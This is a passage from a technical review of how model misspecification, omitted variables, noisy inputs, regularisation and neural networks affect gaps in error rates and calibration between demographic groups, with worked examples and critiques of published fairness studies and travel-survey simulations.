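| FNR gap (B minus A) | 0 | +100 points | +27.8 points |
| Accuracy | 52% | 56% | 70% |

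Both logits omit the same curve, which hides the gap in one and inflates it in the other. Neither mean errors nor calibration within groups can distinguish the second model from the correct one, because everyone in A has a score of 0.54 and 54 per cent of them have the outcome. The second model is as good as the correct one for a planner who only needs the expected number of cases in each group, but it fails when someone has to pick out individuals.

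Its group coefficient is again spurious. Being in group B lowers the score by 0.48 in log-odds, from 0.16 in A to −0.32 in B, although group membership has no effect in the correct model.

Equal group sizes protected against group errors in the first example, where the groups differed in their average $x$ but had the same spread. They don't in this example, where both averages are zero and A has more people far from the centre. A flat line gives everyone the same prediction, so it misses this difference whatever the group sizes.

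The size of the distortion also depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.45, the logit on $x$ would predict "yes" for everyone. At 0.40, the logit with the group variable would do the same, and its gap would fall from 100 points to zero. The correct model's gap stays at 27.8 points for any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7. Real inputs usually have some straight-line relationship with the outcome, so a real logit will seldom give everyone in a group the same prediction. But a model that misses part of the signal tends to produce scores closer to the average, and when a group's average is below the cut-off, more of its actual positives also score below it.

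### Slopes that differ between groups

A missing interaction can create a gap in prediction error between groups even when the inherent gap is zero. For example, a sample might contain 800 urban and 200 rural residents, with half of each group on a high income and half on a low one. Among urban residents, 80 per cent of those on a high income and 20 per cent of those on a low income use ride-hailing. Among rural residents the shares are reversed, perhaps because richer households there own more cars. Half of urban residents and half of rural residents therefore use ride-hailing.

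A logit with income and a rural indicator must give both places the same income slope. The share of users is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 among all high-income people and 0.32 among low-income people. The fitted logit assigns these probabilities in both places and gives the rural indicator a weight of zero. With a cut-off of one half, the model misses 20 per cent of urban users and 80 per cent of rural ones, a gap of 60 points, even though its mean error is zero in both groups. Adding a column for income multiplied by the rural indicator would bring the false negative rate to 20 per cent in each place.

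The majority determines the common slope because it has more people. In a straight-line regression with a group variable, the common slope is an average of the slopes that would fit each group separately, weighted by each group's size times its variance of $x$. A logit has no formula this simple, but it behaves similarly. If the city and the countryside had equal populations, the two slopes would cancel and everyone would get a score of 0.5, which would remove the difference between the groups by making the model useless for both.

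It can be hard to tell from data whether a model is missing a curve or an interaction. In the first example, with $y=x^2$, the best separate lines have a slope of 0 in the larger group and 2 in the smaller one, and the fitted model's slope of 0.4 is their weighted average. An analyst who added an interaction between $x$ and group would therefore find a strong one, although the same curve applies to both groups. The interaction would reduce the mean squared error caused by the wrong shape to 2 in both groups, but a single column for $x^2$ would reduce it to zero without a group variable.

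Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for such losses in medical prediction. They compared a model that uses group attributes, such as age band and sex, with a generic model that does not. Under their standard, which they call fair use, every group should get predictions at least as accurate as the generic model's, and no group should get more accurate predictions by reporting a different group's attributes.

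In one of their constructed cases, three groups need different intercepts and one of them also needs its own slope. A model with a separate intercept for each group but one common slope improves predictions for the other two groups and worsens them for the group that needs its own slope. They also prove that no group's predictions get worse on the training data if the model does as well for each group as a model fitted to that group alone.

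One example with real data comes from screening 1,152 people for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. Adding sex and age band to a logit model lowered the training error from 20.4 to 19.4 per cent. The error fell most for women under 30, from 38.1 to 26.8 per cent. But it rose from 19.3 to 21.9 per cent for women aged 60 or over, and from 23.9 to 26.7 per cent for men under 30. The model had one indicator for sex and a set for age bands, but no interaction between them.

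These two increases amount to about three women out of 123 and one man out of 49, which is thin evidence by itself, though the paper reports the same effects on test data. A stronger sign of missing interactions is that the overall test error fell from 34.2 to 26.2 per cent when the researchers fitted a separate logit to each of the six groups, but at least one group did 7.8 points worse than with the generic model. A group of about 50 people provides very little data for 26 inputs.

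Across six clinical datasets, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that adding group attributes to a logit in the usual way significantly worsened predictions for at least one group in most cases. In a model of deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, the groups that lost accuracy were Black men and men recorded as neither Black nor white. Such losses also occurred with neural networks and random forests, so a rigid functional form cannot be the only cause. Other possible causes they mention are limited data and selecting models for their accuracy across the whole population.

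### Omitted variables and the limits of the published theory

Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021), in *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, give the most direct theory of group differences in mean error. They define bias as the mean error in the protected group minus the mean error in the other group, and they assume the data have no sampling bias or false labels. A correctly specified model then has zero bias, even when the groups have different outcomes and the inputs are correlated with group membership.

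Their main results concern an omitted variable. Suppose the true relationship is $y=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ plus noise, and the analyst fits a line on $x_1$ alone. The overall mean error is still zero. Writing $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the differences between the groups' averages of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference in mean error is

$$\beta_2\left[\frac{\text{Cov}(x_1,x_2)}{\text{Var}(x_1)}\,\Delta_1-\Delta_2\right]$$

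The fraction measures how well $x_1$ stands in for the missing input. If the groups' difference in $x_1$ fully accounts for their difference in $x_2$, the two terms cancel and both mean errors are zero. (Another of the paper's propositions states that the group errors are nonzero unless both inputs have equal averages in the two groups. That is too strong, as this formula shows.)

Because the errors cancel over the population, two groups of equal size always have mean errors of equal magnitude and opposite sign. Fu and colleagues call this the worst case, a label that could mislead because equal group sizes don't make the errors large. In the example with $y=x^2$, two groups of equal size both had a mean error of zero.

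For a yes-or-no outcome, they similarly prove that a probit model produces a gap unless the omitted variable has the same average in both groups. But the proof assumes that $x_2$ has the same variance within each group as in the whole population. Different group averages would add to the population's variance, so this assumption already implies that the averages are equal and the gap is zero. A simpler argument supports the conclusion better. If $x_1$ has the same distribution in both groups, any prediction based on $x_1$ alone has the same average in both, so the difference in mean error must equal the whole difference in average outcomes.

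That is also the situation in their simulations. They generated 10,000 people per group, with $x_1$ averaging 1 in both groups and $x_2$ averaging 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. When the true model was a logit in both inputs but the fitted logit used only $x_1$, the groups' mean errors differed by 0.358. The fitted model overestimated the first group's risk by about 18 percentage points and underestimated the second group's by about as much. When the fitted logit used both inputs, the difference was about 0.001.

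The published table needs some care. Fu and colleagues define error as predicted minus actual, but the signs in the table follow actual minus predicted. Several sizes also differ from what the stated parameters imply:

| True relationship | Fitted model | Inputs | Published difference | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | $x_1$ | 2.02 | 2 |
| Logit | Logit | $x_1$ | 0.358 | about 0.345 |
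| Probit | Probit | $x_1$ | 0.449 | about 0.421 |
| Linear | Random forest | $x_1$ | 0.982 | 2 |
| Polynomial | Linear | $x_1$ | 2.02 | 9 |
| Polynomial | Linear | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.752 | 0 |

The linear and logit rows are close enough, but the polynomial rows are not. When the true relationship includes squares and a product of the inputs, the average outcomes are 2.5 and 11.5, so a model with $x_1$ alone must have a difference of 9. The published figure is 2.02, the same as in the linear row, and may be a copying error.

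The last row matters more, because it is the paper's only evidence that a wrong functional form leads to different group errors even with no input missing. With the stated parameters, the best straight line in both inputs gives a difference in group error of exactly zero, even though it captures none of the curvature. The simulation therefore does not support the general claim, although the example with groups of 80 and 20 per cent shows that the claim is right.

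The random forest, which averages many decision trees, appears to halve the gap in the linear case, although no function of $x_1$ could do that. Fu and colleagues most likely scored the forest on its own training data, where each tree has already been fitted to some of the outcomes it is predicting. On new people the gap would be 2 again. Any comparison between a logit and a more flexible model can mislead in the same way if the models are scored on their training data.

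None of the fitted models in these simulations included the group variable. If the linear and logit models had included it, the first-order conditions would have made their mean errors zero in both groups. The variable would then have been a proxy for the omitted $x_2$ rather than for a missing curve.

### Simplicity and the incentive to use group membership

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove a general theorem similar to the spurious group coefficient result. They consider a college or an employer that ranks applicants by their true value, which depends on their features but not on their group. They assume that members of the disadvantaged group are less likely to have the features that go with high value, in the sense that for any two sets of features, the one with the higher value has a higher ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants. The proof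 also assumes that different sets of applicants do not have equal average values by coincidence.

The decision-maker simplifies by sorting applicants into cells and giving everyone in a cell the cell's average value. If the cells ignore group membership and at least one of them mixes applicants of different value, splitting the cells by group makes the ranking more accurate at some admission rates and never less accurate. It also lowers the disadvantaged group's share of places at some rates and never raises it. Simplifying therefore gives a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy a reason to use group membership, which they would not have had with the full information.

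Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading essays. If disadvantaged students less often have strong essays because they come from poorer schools, their disadvantage becomes a clue to the quality of their unread essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased after the laws took effect.

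The theorem is about cell averages, so it doesn't cover logits in general, but it does describe what happened in the two-risk population. There the logit on $x$ put everyone into a single cell with a score of 0.48, and the group variable split that cell into 0.54 and 0.42. In the theorem, the extra information always counts against the disadvantaged group, but in other logits the direction can differ. In the example with $y=x^2$, the coefficient was positive for the smaller group and would have been negative with the opposite curve.

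A second theorem in the paper covers simple rules, in which each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open, as in a short decision tree. For every such rule, some more complex rule does at least as well at every admission rate on both the average value of those admitted and the disadvantaged group's share of them. At one or more rates, it does strictly better on both.

A more accurate model is not necessarily fairer, as the paper's worked example shows. Applicants have two yes-or-no features and are valuable only if they have both. Advantaged applicants have the first feature with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, while disadvantaged applicants have them with probabilities 0.1 and about 0.2. The groups are equal in size, and the college admits 37 per cent of all applicants. A simple rule that uses only the first feature gives the disadvantaged group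 10 per cent of the places, and 74 per cent of those admitted have both features.

The improved rule first selects the disadvantaged applicants who have both features, then fills the remaining places from the other applicants who have the first feature. This raises the two figures only slightly, to 10.6 and 74.2 per cent. Ranking everyone by true value raises the second figure to 100 per cent but lowers the disadvantaged group's share of places to 2.7 per cent.

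## What a neural network changes and what it leaves

A neural network removes one restriction of the logit, its fixed functional form. How much this changes the gap in prediction error between groups depends on how much of the gap came from that restriction and on what new errors the network makes. Chen and colleagues' decomposition of prediction error separates these sources of error.

### Bias, variance and noise

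Imagine drawing many training samples of the same size and fitting the same kind of model to each. For people with inputs $x$, let $m(x)$ be the average outcome, $\hat f(x)$ the prediction of a model fitted to one sample, and $\bar f(x)$ the average of these predictions over all samples. The expected squared error is

$$E[(y-\hat f)^2]=\underbrace{E[(y-m)^2]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(\bar f-m)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{E[(\hat f-\bar f)^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

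Chen and colleagues average each part over the members of a group. With $N_a$, $B_a$ and $V_a$ for the averages in group $a$, the difference in error between two groups is

$$\Gamma=\left|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\right|$$

In the example with $y=x^2$, the straight line without a group variable had squared errors of 2.24 in the larger group and 4.47 in the smaller one, solely because it had the wrong shape. With unlimited data, these errors are the two groups' bias terms. A network with enough units could bring both close to zero, which would reduce the smaller group's error by about twice as much.

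Making a model more flexible can increase its variance, most of all where there are few people to learn from. In a linear regression, fitting $k$ weights to $n$ people adds roughly $\sigma^2k/n$ to the squared error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, so fitting 26 weights to a group of 50 people can add 0.13, equivalent to missing everyone's true risk by 36 percentage points. If the wrong functional form causes a typical miss of 10 points, the group needs about 650 members before fitting 26 separate weights for it is sure to reduce the error. These figures don't apply directly to a network, which shares most of its weights between groups, but it still has to learn a pattern that exists only in a small group from that group's members.

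No choice of model reduces the noise, which includes the effect of omitted variables.

The same decomposition holds for yes-or-no mistakes, including the FNR and FPR, but the parts can then offset one another, because variance reduces mistakes where a model is usually wrong, although it adds to them where the model is usually right. Suppose someone has a true risk of 0.7, so that "yes" is the best prediction, and 80 per cent of the fitted models predict "no". The chance of a mistake is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. If the models become less consistent and only 60 per cent predict "no", the chance of a mistake falls to 0.54.

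Chen and colleagues point out that noise cancels when two models are compared on the same data, so any difference between the models' group gaps in error must come from bias and variance. This is exact for squared error but only approximate for yes-or-no mistakes, because there the weight on the noise term depends on how often a model makes the best prediction.

### An experiment with incomes

Chen and colleagues applied these ideas to census data on 32,561 Americans, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. About 30 per cent of the men did and 10 per cent of the women. The model was a random forest that did not use gender, and its error rates on test data were as follows:

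| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 44.8% | 38.8% | +6.0 points |
| FPR | 3.3% | 11.1% | −7.8 points |

When the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference in FNR shrank by 40 per cent. The researchers extrapolated the trend to unlimited data and estimated that differences of 4 points in FNR and 8 points in FPR would remain, so more data would reduce only the FNR difference. They estimated more noise among men than among women, which suggests that much of the remaining difference is inherent. However, the women's FNR has a margin of error of 6.4 points, so the split between what more data would remove and what would remain is rough. Results were similar for logistic regression, and the researchers did not test a neural network.

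They also searched for subgroups with unusually large differences. Among executives and managers, the forest missed 41 per cent of the high-earning women and 16 per cent of the high-earning men. They suggest this is because the recorded inputs explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, a finer classification of managerial jobs would help more than a different model.

Their study of 13,244 book reviews had a different result. Only 18 per cent of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error of predicted ratings was 0.36 for these and 0.22 for books by men. When the researchers trained a linear regression on more and more reviews of women's books and kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed, the error for women fell well below the error for men. They concluded that more data could eliminate the difference. Their extrapolation is weaker evidence for this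 than the experiment, because it implies that a model with unlimited data could predict star ratings from text to within about 0.03 stars, which is hard to believe.

### Equal noise in the inputs, unequal errors

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show that noise can produce a gap in prediction error between groups even when everyone's inputs have the same amount of it.

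Their illustration is a university entrance exam. The outcome $y$ equals an applicant's true knowledge $z$, but the model sees only $x=z+u$, an earlier test score with random error $u$. In the larger group, which has two thirds of the applicants, $z$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. In the smaller group it has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The error $u$ has a variance of 1 for everybody. (The paper describes the group with a mean of 4 as the larger one, but the published line fits only if it is the smaller.)

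The variance of $z$ over all applicants is 8/3, so only 8/11 of the variance in test scores reflects knowledge. The best line is accordingly flatter than the truth, with a slope of 8/11 rather than 1, and it pulls every prediction towards the overall mean of 2. For a true slope of $\beta$ and a difference $\Delta\mu$ between the groups' means, the groups' mean errors differ in size by

$$\frac{\text{Var}(u)}{\text{Var}(z)+\text{Var}(u)}\,\beta\,\Delta\mu=\frac{3}{11}\times1\times3=0.82$$

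Khani and Liang consider only straight lines. If both groups' knowledge and the errors are normally distributed, one can also work out the best prediction of any shape, which is what an ideal network would learn:

| Mean error | Larger group | Smaller group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line on the test score | +0.27 | −0.55 | −0.82 |
| Best possible curve on the test score | +0.22 | −0.43 | −0.65 |
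| Line on the test score and group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curve does better because a high test score suggests that the applicant belongs to the smaller group, so the curve can pull the prediction towards that group's mean instead. But this removes only a fifth of the difference. The rest is due to applicants whose scores could come from either group.

Adding the group variable removes the difference in mean error, but its coefficient is 1.8, so of two applicants who know equally much, the one in the smaller group gets a prediction 1.8 higher on average. In the example with $y=x^2$, the group coefficient fell to zero once the model had the right curve. Here it would remain in any network, because group membership helps to interpret a noisy score. The squared errors also remain unequal, at 0.34 in the larger group and 0.52 in the smaller one.

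Khani and Liang then added noise to the inputs of three real datasets. In data on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the difference in squared error between racial groups grew with the noise. In data on 20,798 law students, the difference between racial groups also grew if the model left out the group variable, but the difference between men and women did not, because their inputs were similar to begin with. Leaving out inputs altogether, which is equivalent to making them infinitely noisy, had similar effects. Survey answers about income or distance travelled contain a lot of noise. Some of the gap in prediction error between rural and urban respondents to a travel survey may therefore come from noisy answers, even if rural answers are no noisier than urban ones.

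### What low loss guarantees

Networks usually achieve a lower loss than a plain logit when the truth is curved and data are plentiful. Liu and colleagues show what this implies for groups. Let $L(f)$ be a model's squared error and $L^*$ the squared error of the true risk given the inputs and group membership. The average distance between a group's scores and the share of positives at those scores is then at most

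$$2\sqrt{\frac{L(f)-L^*}{P(\text{group})}}$$

For squared error, the excess loss $L(f)-L^*$ is the average squared distance between the model's score and the true risk. If this average is low, scores are close to the true risk for most people, and a group whose scores are close to the true risk is nearly calibrated. The formula includes the group's share of the population because a small group contributes little to the average. An excess loss of 0.0004 corresponds to a typical error of 2 points and gives a bound of 4.5 points for a group with 80 per cent of the population and 18 points for one with 5 per cent.

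They also split the excess loss into three parts. The first is the distance between the fitted model and the best model of its type, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is the distance between that best model and the best prediction from the inputs, which a wrong functional form increases. The third is the loss that adding group membership to the inputs would remove. A network can shrink the second part, may enlarge the first and has no effect on the third unless it receives the group variable.

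The guarantee does not depend on the type of model, so it covers a logit with the right terms just as it covers a neural network. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on census data, logistic regressions were close to calibrated by race and gender, even when neither was an input. Removing inputs or penalising the weights more heavily increased both the loss and the differences between groups.

A network with low loss can still have unequal error rates across groups, because even the true risk has an inherent gap. Its error rates can also be far from their inherent values. Suppose everyone in a group has a true risk of 0.51 and the model predicts 0.49. The excess loss within the group is only 0.0004, but with a cut-off of one half the FNR is 100 per cent instead of zero. Two networks with almost the same loss can therefore have very different FNR gaps if many people are close to the cut-off.

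### Calibration in many groups at once

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated within each of a collection of overlapping groups, such as women, rural residents and rural women. The paper also gave a procedure that repeatedly finds a group whose scores are miscalibrated and corrects them.

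Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove that networks can reach this state just by minimising their loss. Suppose a network with $n$ units scores some group too low, and a small network with $k$ units can pick that group out. Attaching the small network to raise those scores gives a network of about $n+k$ units with a lower loss. So if $k$ more units would barely improve the best achievable loss, a network that is already near the best for its size cannot have a large error in any such group. The best loss starts at 1 or below and cannot fall below zero, so $k$ more units can help much at only a limited number of sizes. A plain logit lacks this property, because adding such a correction usually produces a model that is no longer a plain logit.

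A network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for its size is multicalibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes. This guarantee is weak for small networks. To guarantee a mean error below 10 points in a group with a tenth of the population, $\alpha$ must be at most 0.0001. Even if ten units are enough to identify the group ($k=10$), there may be 120,000 sizes at which the guarantee fails, and Zheng and colleagues' network had 600 hidden units. The theorem also assumes that the loss over the whole population is nearly minimal, and does not consider whether training on a finite sample achieves this. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness "comes for free".

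Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, measured how well calibrated ordinary models are in their worst group. They used five tabular datasets with 10 to 20 overlapping groups each, defined by attributes such as race, sex and age. On the MEPS data, a US survey of medical spending, they obtained these results before any correction:

| Model | Calibration error in the worst group | Accuracy |
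|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 86.6% |
| Neural network | 0.086 | 86.4% |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 86.3% |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 85.0% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 85.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 71.4% |

The network and the logistic regression are practically tied. A single decision tree can also represent curves and interactions, but its error is twice as large, so flexibility alone evidently doesn't produce calibration. The tie isn't evidence that a network never helps, because the logistic regression was just as accurate here and there may have been little misspecification to remove.

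Correcting the network's scores with a multicalibration algorithm gave no significant improvement on these data. On HMDA, a dataset of US mortgage applications, it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 for networks, random forests and logistic regression. For the poorly calibrated models, isotonic regression, a standard method that corrects all scores without using group membership, often did nearly as well. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty with multicalibration algorithms to the way they round predictions at every step.

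### How training can work against small groups

A network that could represent a small group's pattern may still fail to learn it. In the example with reversed income slopes, ride-hailing use rose with income among 800 urban residents and fell among 200 rural ones. Let $h$ be 1 for a high income and −1 for a low one, and let $r$ be 1 for rural residents and 0 for urban ones. The score $bh+c\,hr$ can represent the true pattern exactly, with $b=1.39$ and $c=-2.77$.

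Subtracting the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(b^2+c^2)$ from the log-likelihood shrinks $c$ more than $b$, because everyone's data affect $b$ but only the 200 rural residents' data affect $c$. At $\lambda=97$ the two weights cancel for rural residents, who all get a score of 0.5. With a heavier penalty, the model applies the urban pattern to rural residents and misses 80 per cent of rural users, just as it would without an interaction term. High-income urban residents still get a score of about 0.65, on the right side of the cut-off. With ten times as many people in the same proportions, the penalty would have to be ten times as heavy to have the same effect.

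Stopping early has a similar effect. If training starts with both weights at zero and takes steps of 0.1 along the gradient of the average log-likelihood, the model at first learns the urban slope for everybody. The slope for rural residents takes about 120 steps to get the right sign. By then the score of high-income urban residents has reached 0.69. In this example the overall loss is still falling, so an analyst watching it would keep training. But a network with many noisy inputs may start to overfit before it has learned the rural pattern, and the analyst would then stop too soon for the rural residents.

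For this reason, Chen and colleagues caution that standard regularisation may not preserve fairness. In their preliminary tests on real data, fitting a separate model to each group raised the error for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's data.

However, more training does not always help small groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) studies a model trained on two groups together. It divides the difference in the groups' test errors by the difference that would arise if each group had its own model, and calls a ratio above 1 bias amplification. It gives exact formulas for penalised linear regression and for a simple network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, when samples and models are very large.

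In this theory, amplification can occur even when the groups are equal in size. It is worst when there are about as many inputs as people and the network has more weights than people. With a heavy penalty or a short training time, the ratio stays near 1, because neither kind of model has learned much. As training continues, the ratio rises in a network with more weights than people, so stopping early helps, but it generally falls in a smaller network, where more training helps.

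This differs from the ride-hailing example because late training there added the rural pattern, whereas in an oversized network it can add chance features of the sample. Most travel surveys have dozens of inputs and thousands of respondents. For data with many more people than inputs, Subramonian and colleagues find that the difference between groups falls as the network grows, then levels off above zero. Their theory has no ReLUs, so it cannot include the benefit of learning a curve, and they note that real networks may behave differently.

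Training on both groups together can also help the group with worse data. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits coloured red or green, Subramonian and colleagues mislabelled 5 per cent of the red digits and 25 per cent of the green ones in the training data. Errors differed much more between the colours with separate networks than with a single network trained on both, because training on the more accurately labelled red digits also helped the single network classify the green ones.

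Irrelevant inputs can also create a difference in error between groups. If some inputs vary only in the minority group and a model puts weight on them, the resulting errors affect only that group. The theory shows that a larger network doesn't necessarily remove this difference. This fits earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, in which very large models did worse on minority groups when the data contained misleading correlations.

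### Removing the bends

If the nonlinear part of a network improves accuracy for small groups, removing it should reduce their accuracy most. Das, Romanelli and Fioretto (2024) report a practically motivated test of this in *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference*. Computing a ReLU on encrypted data is slow, so engineers replace many of a network's ReLUs with linear functions and accept a small loss of accuracy.

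In a toy problem with a curved boundary between a large and a small class, a network with all its ReLUs correctly classified 100 per cent of the majority and 93 per cent of the minority. A second network, trained from scratch with half of its ReLUs made linear, had nearly the same overall accuracy (99.0 instead of 99.3 per cent) but correctly classified only 88 per cent of the minority. Practically the whole loss in accuracy fell on the minority, which made up a tenth of the cases.

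The researchers found the same pattern in image networks. On a set of more than 20,000 photographs of faces, removing ReLUs hardly affected accuracy for white people, who made up 43 per cent of the images. Accuracy fell substantially for people labelled "other", who made up 7 per cent, and the cruder of two removal methods reduced it almost to zero.

Part of the explanation is that training balances the groups by size. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of group $a$'s average loss, which measures how quickly that loss changes as the weights change. At the minimum of the overall loss, the gradients weighted by group shares add up to zero. With shares of 80 and 20 per cent,

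$$0.8\,g_0+0.2\,g_1=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert g_1\rVert=4\,\lVert g_0\rVert$$

A small change in the weights can therefore change the smaller group's loss four times as much as the larger group's. Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on each group's extra loss that grows with the gradient and curvature of that group's loss. Curvature tends to be higher when more of a group's members are close to the decision boundary. An upper bound cannot prove that small groups must have more extra loss, but in the experiments small groups had larger gradients and their members were closer to the boundary.

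The evidence bears only indirectly on logits and social groups. In the toy problem and the image tests, the groups were also the classes the network had to tell apart, so "minority accuracy" is the share of a rare class that the network recognises. A loss in that accuracy could reflect the rarity of the outcome rather than a different pattern within a social group. A logit fitted to survey data also differs from a trained image network with parts removed. Still, the toy result shows how a more linear model can look almost as good overall but be clearly worse for the few people whose cases need a nonlinear one.

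### When a network should narrow a gap

A network should help most when the logit misses a curve or an interaction that matters in the range of inputs where most of the disadvantaged group falls. The group also needs enough members in the training data, probably hundreds rather than dozens, and the inputs must record what drives the outcome. When the income slopes have opposite signs in the two groups and the penalty is light, a network should cut the FNR gap from 60 points to nearly zero, because the inherent gap is zero.

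A neural network should make little difference if the logit already contains the right terms, or if the gap comes from an omitted variable. With noisy inputs it may recover a little, as the best curve did for the entrance exam. If both models include the group variable and the planner needs only each group's expected total, the network can improve very little, because the logit's mean error for each group is already zero in the training data.

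In other cases a network should widen the gap. The logit on $x$ that predicted "no" for everyone had an FNR gap of zero. A network that learned the true risks would be more accurate, but it would raise the gap to the inherent 27.8 points. A network can also widen a gap by overfitting a small group, which is harmful.

Sample size helps to tell these cases apart. A gap caused by overfitting shrinks as the sample grows, but a gap caused by a curve missing from the logit persists until someone adds the curve. An inherent gap persists in both the logit and the neural network.

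## Tests on simulated data with a linear and a curved truth

Before turning to surveys, Zheng and colleagues compared a plain logit and a neural network on simulated data, where one can compute the inherent gap. They generated one set of artificial travellers from a linear rule and another from a curved one, and fitted both models to each set.

### How the artificial travellers are made

Each traveller has a group variable $z$, which is 0 for the disadvantaged group, an input $x$ that tends to be lower in that group, such as income, and a list $k$ of other inputs that have nothing to do with group. The outcome $y$ depends on $x$ and $k$ but never directly on $z$. The recipe has four steps:

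1. Draw $x$ and a hidden variable $a$ from a normal distribution in which both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is $c$.
2. Set $z=1$ if $a\ge 0$ and $z=0$ otherwise. The hidden variable has no further use.
3. Draw every element of $k$ independently from a standard normal distribution.
4. Compute the utility $V$ and let $y$ be 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-V})$.

The utility takes one of two forms:

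$$\text{linear: } V=x+\sum_j w_jk_j\qquad\quad \text{quadratic: } V=-0.5+x+0.5x^2+\sum_j\left(w_jk_j+u_jk_j^2\right)$$

Each $w_j$ and $u_j$ is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The covariance $c$ takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Since $\text{Cov}(z,x)=c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, the covariance between group and input is then 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The case $c=1$ is extreme because $a$ and $x$ are then the same number, so everyone in the disadvantaged group has a lower $x$ than anyone in the other group.

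By default, the simulated data have a million cases, five explanatory variables and a $\text{Cov}(z,x)$ of 0.2. Zheng and colleagues change one of these settings at a time.

They also replace any quadratic dataset in which the rarer outcome makes up less than 30 per cent of cases, and continue until it makes up 40 to 50 per cent in every dataset. The imbalance arises because the average utility in a dataset is half the number of positive $u_j$ minus half the number of negative ones. This averages zero over many draws of the weights, but it can be well above or below zero in any single draw. The remaining datasets are therefore mostly those in which upward and downward curves cancel out and the average probability is close to the cut-off of one half.

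### The models and the runs

Both models receive $z$, $x$ and $k$. The logit has no squared or product terms. The network has three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, with a dropout rate of 0.01, so training randomly switches off 1 per cent of the units at each step. It trains for 50 passes through the data, in batches of 1,000 cases with a step size of 0.0001. Zheng and colleagues keep the version with the lowest training loss. Their code is public.

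For each setting, they generate three datasets and run five trials of five-fold cross-validation on each. In every trial, they split the data into fifths and test on each fifth in turn after training on the other four. This gives 75 fits of each model per setting. The error bars in their charts are 1.96 times the standard deviation of the results. These bars are a rough guide at best, because the 75 fits share most of their data and come from only three draws of the weights.

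### When the truth is linear

With a linear truth, the logit and the network give nearly the same results. The FNR gap grows with the covariance, while accuracy stays flat. Zheng and colleagues present these results in charts, but one can work out from their parameters what a correct model should show. If the five explanatory variables are $x$ and four elements of $k$, the figures are as follows:

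| $\text{Cov}(z,x)$ | Average $x$, disadvantaged group | Average $x$, other group | Inherent FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 8 points |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 17 points |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 27 points |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 40 points |

At the default covariance, a correct model misses 37 per cent of the positives in the disadvantaged group and 20 per cent in the other. Its accuracy in the whole population is about 72.5 per cent in every row, because the covariance changes only who has which group label and not the population's distribution of $x$, $k$ and $y$.

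The gap shrinks when there are more explanatory variables, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to $x$ having less influence. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since $x$ accounts for half of the variance of the utility when there are four other inputs but only 17 per cent when there are nineteen. Larger samples make the estimates of both the gap and the accuracy more stable.

### When the truth is quadratic

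When the true relationship is quadratic, the logit is less accurate than the network, and its FNR gap is larger at every positive covariance. Adding explanatory variables shrinks the gap but not the part that Zheng and colleagues attribute to misspecification.

The network's gap also grows with the covariance, because the inherent gap does. Pfohl and colleagues call this covariate shift, where the groups have different inputs but the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way in both. The best prediction from the inputs is then also the best one for each group, so knowing the group does not improve it.

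The charts lack a third curve for the true risk, which Zheng and colleagues knew for every simulated traveller. It would have shown how far the logit's gap between groups exceeded the gap under the true risk, and whether the network had removed all of that excess. In the linear case, the logit can stand in for the true risk because it contains the true model and is trained on a million cases. In the quadratic case, neither model is certain to be an adequate substitute.

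### Why the logit's gap is larger

One explanation, which Zheng and colleagues do not give, is the symmetry of their design. The distribution of $x$ in one group is the mirror image of its distribution in the other, so $x^2$ has the same average in both groups and is uncorrelated with $x$. A straight-line regression of the utility on $x$, $z$ and $k$ would therefore recover the correct weights on $x$ and $k$ and give the group variable a weight of zero. A logit behaves approximately the same way, except that all its weights shrink towards zero. Omitting the squares loses information but does not bias the logit's average score against either group.

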